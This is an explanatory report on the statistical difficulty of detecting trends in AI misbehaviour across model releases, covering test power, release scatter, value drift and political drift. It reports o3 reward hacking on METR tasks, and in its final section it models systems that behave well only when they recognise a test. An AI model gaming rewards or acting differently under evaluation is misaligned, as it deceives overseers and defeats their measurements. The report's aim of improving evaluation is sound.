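Kaur distinguishes between certifying that one system's rate is below some limit and comparing two systems to see whether their rates differ. Tracking a trend requires comparison, which takes many more prompts than certification.

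Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench had a power of 22.6%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per system in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. At 3,679 prompts, the evaluator would expect about 37 harmful replies from one system and 18 from the other.

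The table compares the two tasks. Its first row and the certification figures come from Kaur, and the other comparison figures use the same formula.

| Harm rate | Prompts for certification (a clean result would be less than 5% likely at this rate) | Prompts per system to detect a halving with 80% power, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 371,000 |

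AdvBench has enough prompts that a result with no failures rules out a failure rate of 1%, but a comparison of two releases would miss a drop from 1% to 0.5% more than three times out of four. Reusing the same prompts helps only if both releases tend to fail on the same ones.

The power figures reflect each suite's size, not its quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites don't all measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a system should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

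The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, but people who write these suites often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has ten prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Evaluators also have to count the same thing for each release. Kaur cites a test in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model answered each of 328 prompts five times. The report flagged four prompts, a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but it doesn't give the number of harmful replies out of the 1,640. If a report on a later model counted replies instead of prompts, the rate could appear to fall even if the behaviour had not changed.

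### Tests that provoke the behaviour

Evaluators need fewer runs if they choose situations in which the behaviour is common. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. Detecting that the rate has halved takes about 93 runs per release if it starts at 30%, compared with about 5,300 if it starts at 0.7%.

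The saving is smaller than this suggests if many of the runs repeat the same task. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. The trend on tasks that provoke the behaviour may also differ from the trend on other tasks. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the whole scoring function, which made cheating easier and may have led it to think of cheating.

The large difference between the two sets also makes a combined rate sensitive to the mix of runs. If an evaluator who had used only HCAST replaced 2% of the runs with RE-Bench runs, o3's overall rate of cheating would rise from 0.7% to about 1.3%.

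Skilled testers can also provoke rare behaviours by adapting their requests to the system's replies. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts with a harm rate of 0.1%. However, a campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred requests, because each request depends on the earlier replies.

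### How much successive releases differ

Even when a behaviour is common enough to measure, differences between releases can hide a slow trend. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open-weight model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with the same 200 items and three prompt templates each time.

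Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next, counting rises and falls alike. In a simulation where the underlying rates never changed, the average change was 2.22 points. Fan and colleagues warn that this simulation treats the results as independent, so it could overstate or understate the real noise. Of the 40 changes, 19 were falls. Qwen's score on a test of social bias rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43%, so an analyst who saw only the first two generations would have reported a large improvement.

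These results give a rough estimate of release scatter. If the changes follow a normal distribution, an average change of 8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points for a single release, including item noise, compared with the 3.7 points assumed in the coding assistant example. With a standard deviation of 7 points, eight releases over two years could reveal only a trend of about 11 points a year or more.

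The estimate may be too high for other series. Fan and colleagues tested small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and model size also changed in three of the eight steps between generations. Some of the differences may also reflect real trends rather than scatter.

### Pooling trends across developers

One developer rarely has enough releases to show a weak trend, but pooling releases from several developers may reveal it. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tried this with 22 model versions from six families.

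Mitic and colleagues gave each model ten scenarios in which two of five values conflict: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little money asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The model can write it, which favours autonomy, or first help the user think through the decision, which they count as helpfulness. They wrote each scenario in 21 wordings and ran each wording twice, swapping the options the second time, for 420 trials per model. They counted a choice only if the model made it both times. A value's weight is its share of the counted choices, so the five weights add up to 100%.

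To test for a trend, they then took these steps:

1. In each family, they calculated the rank correlation between the order of the versions and the weight on each value. It is −1 if the weight falls with every new version and +1 if it always rises.
2. They multiplied the correlation by the number of steps between versions, so longer series count for more.
3. They added the results across families, which gave one total for each value.
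4. They added the sizes of the five totals, ignoring plus and minus signs, and got 39.3.
5. They shuffled the order of the versions within each family 200,000 times and repeated the calculation.

Only 1.3% of the shuffled records gave a result as large as the real one (p = 0.013). Each shuffle kept a version's five weights together, because when one weight falls, others must rise. The table shows the calculation for autonomy.

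| Family | Versions | Rank correlation | Steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 6 | −0.94 | 5 | −4.7 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.80 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Llama | 4 | −0.80 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.60 | 3 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Grok | 2 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Total | 22 | | | −11.3 |

After a correction for testing five values, the fall in autonomy (p = 0.013) and a rise in equity (p = 0.023) were significant. The other three values showed no significant trend.

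Pooling across families is necessary because four versions have only 24 possible orders. Two of those are a steady rise and a steady fall, so one or the other would occur by chance 8% of the time. A four-version family therefore could never pass a two-sided test at 5% by itself, even if autonomy fell with every version. Using the intermediate versions matters too. When Mitic and colleagues compared only the oldest and newest version in each family, they got a p-value of 0.375.

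The result depends on how much weight each family gets. If all six count equally, the p-value rises to 0.18. Mitic and colleagues reply that two-version families contain almost no information about a trend and shouldn't count as much as GPT's six versions. That is reasonable, and the result is significant under either weighting when only the four longer series are included. But this also excludes Grok, the only family in which autonomy rose.

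A more serious problem is that the shuffling assumes every order is equally likely when there is no trend, which is false if neighbouring releases are autocorrelated. If each of six versions differed from the last by a random step up or down, the weight would move in the same direction at every step about 6% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the versions were independent. The true p-value could therefore be well above 0.013.

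Mitic and colleagues also caution that the noise may differ between versions, though they argue that this can't create a consistent trend. They add that the versions are unevenly spaced in time and that the test doesn't identify a cause. They suggest that all the developers may be responding to similar pressures, such as regulation or the risk to their reputation.

Some evidence counts against the explanation that autonomy fell because safety training worked as intended. From the oldest to the newest version, the share of choices that favoured autonomy fell by an average of 22 points in low-stakes scenarios, such as the resignation letter, but by less than 1 point in high-stakes ones, such as a patient abandoning chemotherapy. However, the high-stakes share was already low in most families, so it had little room to fall.

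The test uses only the order of the versions, not their dates, so it can't show how fast autonomy is declining. With so few versions, it also can't distinguish a gradual decline from a single drop. In the low-stakes scenarios, DeepSeek's older version chose autonomy in 18 of 27 trials and its newer one in 1 of 35. The difference is far too large to be item noise, but two versions are too few to show whether it is part of a trend.

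### Six GPT versions on one test

The GPT series is long enough to consider separately, with six versions that all took the same test. The weight on autonomy fell by 7.6 points between the oldest and newest versions, or about 1.5 points per version.

Mitic and colleagues put the standard error of a model's whole profile at 3.5 points, which implies an error of about 1.6 points for each of the five values if they are equally noisy. By a rough calculation, if this is the only noise and an analyst has to estimate it from the six results, the smallest trend they could detect with 80% power is about 1.4 points per version. If releases also scatter by 3 points, the smallest detectable trend rises to about 3 points per version. The observed fall is therefore near the detection limit in the first case and well below it in the second.

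The weight reached exactly zero with GPT-5, so the series can't show any further decline. From that version on, GPT chose autonomy in none of about 80 trials. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 4% on how often it does so, but the trials are rewordings of only four scenarios, so the limit for other situations could be much higher.

### Testing an unchanged system

Statistical formulas can understate how often an evaluation will report a change when nothing has changed. A direct check is to test the same system repeatedly and analyse the results as though they came from different releases. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could learn to solve new mathematics problems by training on its own answers.

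A common measure of new ability is the share of problems the original model never solved in 128 attempts that the trained model solves at least once. When the original model was tested twice, without any training, it appeared to have gained 7 of 25 such problems, or 28%. Across 110 comparisons of the original model with itself, the average apparent gain was 17.6%.

Evaluators can make the same mistake with rare misbehaviour. Suppose a system misbehaves 1% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and an evaluator runs each prompt 20 times. About 818 prompts will produce no misbehaviour. If the evaluator repeats the test on the same system, about 149 of those 818 will produce some, and a report on "new" misbehaviour would include all 149.

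Xu and colleagues paired 11 evaluations of the same untrained model to make 110 comparisons. Across these, the model appeared to gain 5.8% of the problems, even when a gain required two correct answers instead of one. This stricter rule had seemed sufficient in a smaller set of comparisons, where all seven apparent gains came from a single correct answer. With only four evaluations, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the full result.

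The preferred method combines all the evaluations of the untrained model into one baseline and tests each problem against it, correcting for the number of tests. It flagged no false changes when each of the 11 evaluations was held out in turn and treated as a new model.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether training had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test with 10 prompts suggested a 10-point drop in refusals, which disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. They concluded that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, but did not claim there was none.

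Since retesting one system doesn't capture release scatter, a change that passes this check may still not be part of a trend.

### Political drift

Researchers have tracked political answers more regularly than most other tendencies. For *Changing Tunes* (ICML, 2026), Nogueira and colleagues asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but shifted slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), based on 4,000 answers from different GPT versions, also found that newer models appeared less left-leaning.

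The shifts in *Changing Tunes* often coincided with new releases. If each company had brought out three versions during the study, the 108 weekly results would represent only nine models. The weekly tests still show when the answers changed.

A shorter study shows how small gradual drift can be. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral.

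Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the order of the questions, which changed each day but was the same for both runs on a given day. Extending the gap from one day to 25 added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, whose service changed mid-month. An evaluator who used only same-day runs as a baseline would have mistaken the effect of question order for drift.

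Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes that left little or no trace in the chat interface. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later training cutoff on several days, and its answers changed on exactly those days. According to Vasilyev, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which queried 12 models almost daily, also found gradual drift and sudden changes, some of which matched no known update.

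Evaluation records are also limited because researchers can't retest withdrawn models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3's answers in February with Grok 4.3's in July, but Grok 3 is no longer available. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends monitoring political answers regularly, for example daily or weekly.

### When systems recognise tests

A falling rate of misbehaviour may mean that systems have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test. The measured rate is then

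measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the true rate of misbehaviour stays at 2% while the share of tests that the system recognises rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. An evaluator would report that misbehaviour had halved. If the true rate doubled to 4% over the same period, the measured rate would stay at 1.6%, and the evaluator would see no change.

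Kaur points out that if a system adopts one policy whenever it detects a test, adding more prompts only measures that policy more precisely. Kaur recommends checking a test on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. But if the reference model doesn't recognise the test and the system under evaluation does, the check will make a result showing no harmful behaviour look more reassuring than it is.

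Standard test prompts may be easy to recognise. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. But real queries are mostly harmless, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison.

Evaluators can look for signs of test recognition by also measuring the behaviour on prompts from ordinary use. If the rate falls on the standard test but not on the ordinary prompts, recognition is a plausible explanation. If both rates fall by a similar proportion, a real improvement is more likely. However, detecting the fall in ordinary use may take tens of thousands of prompts per release.
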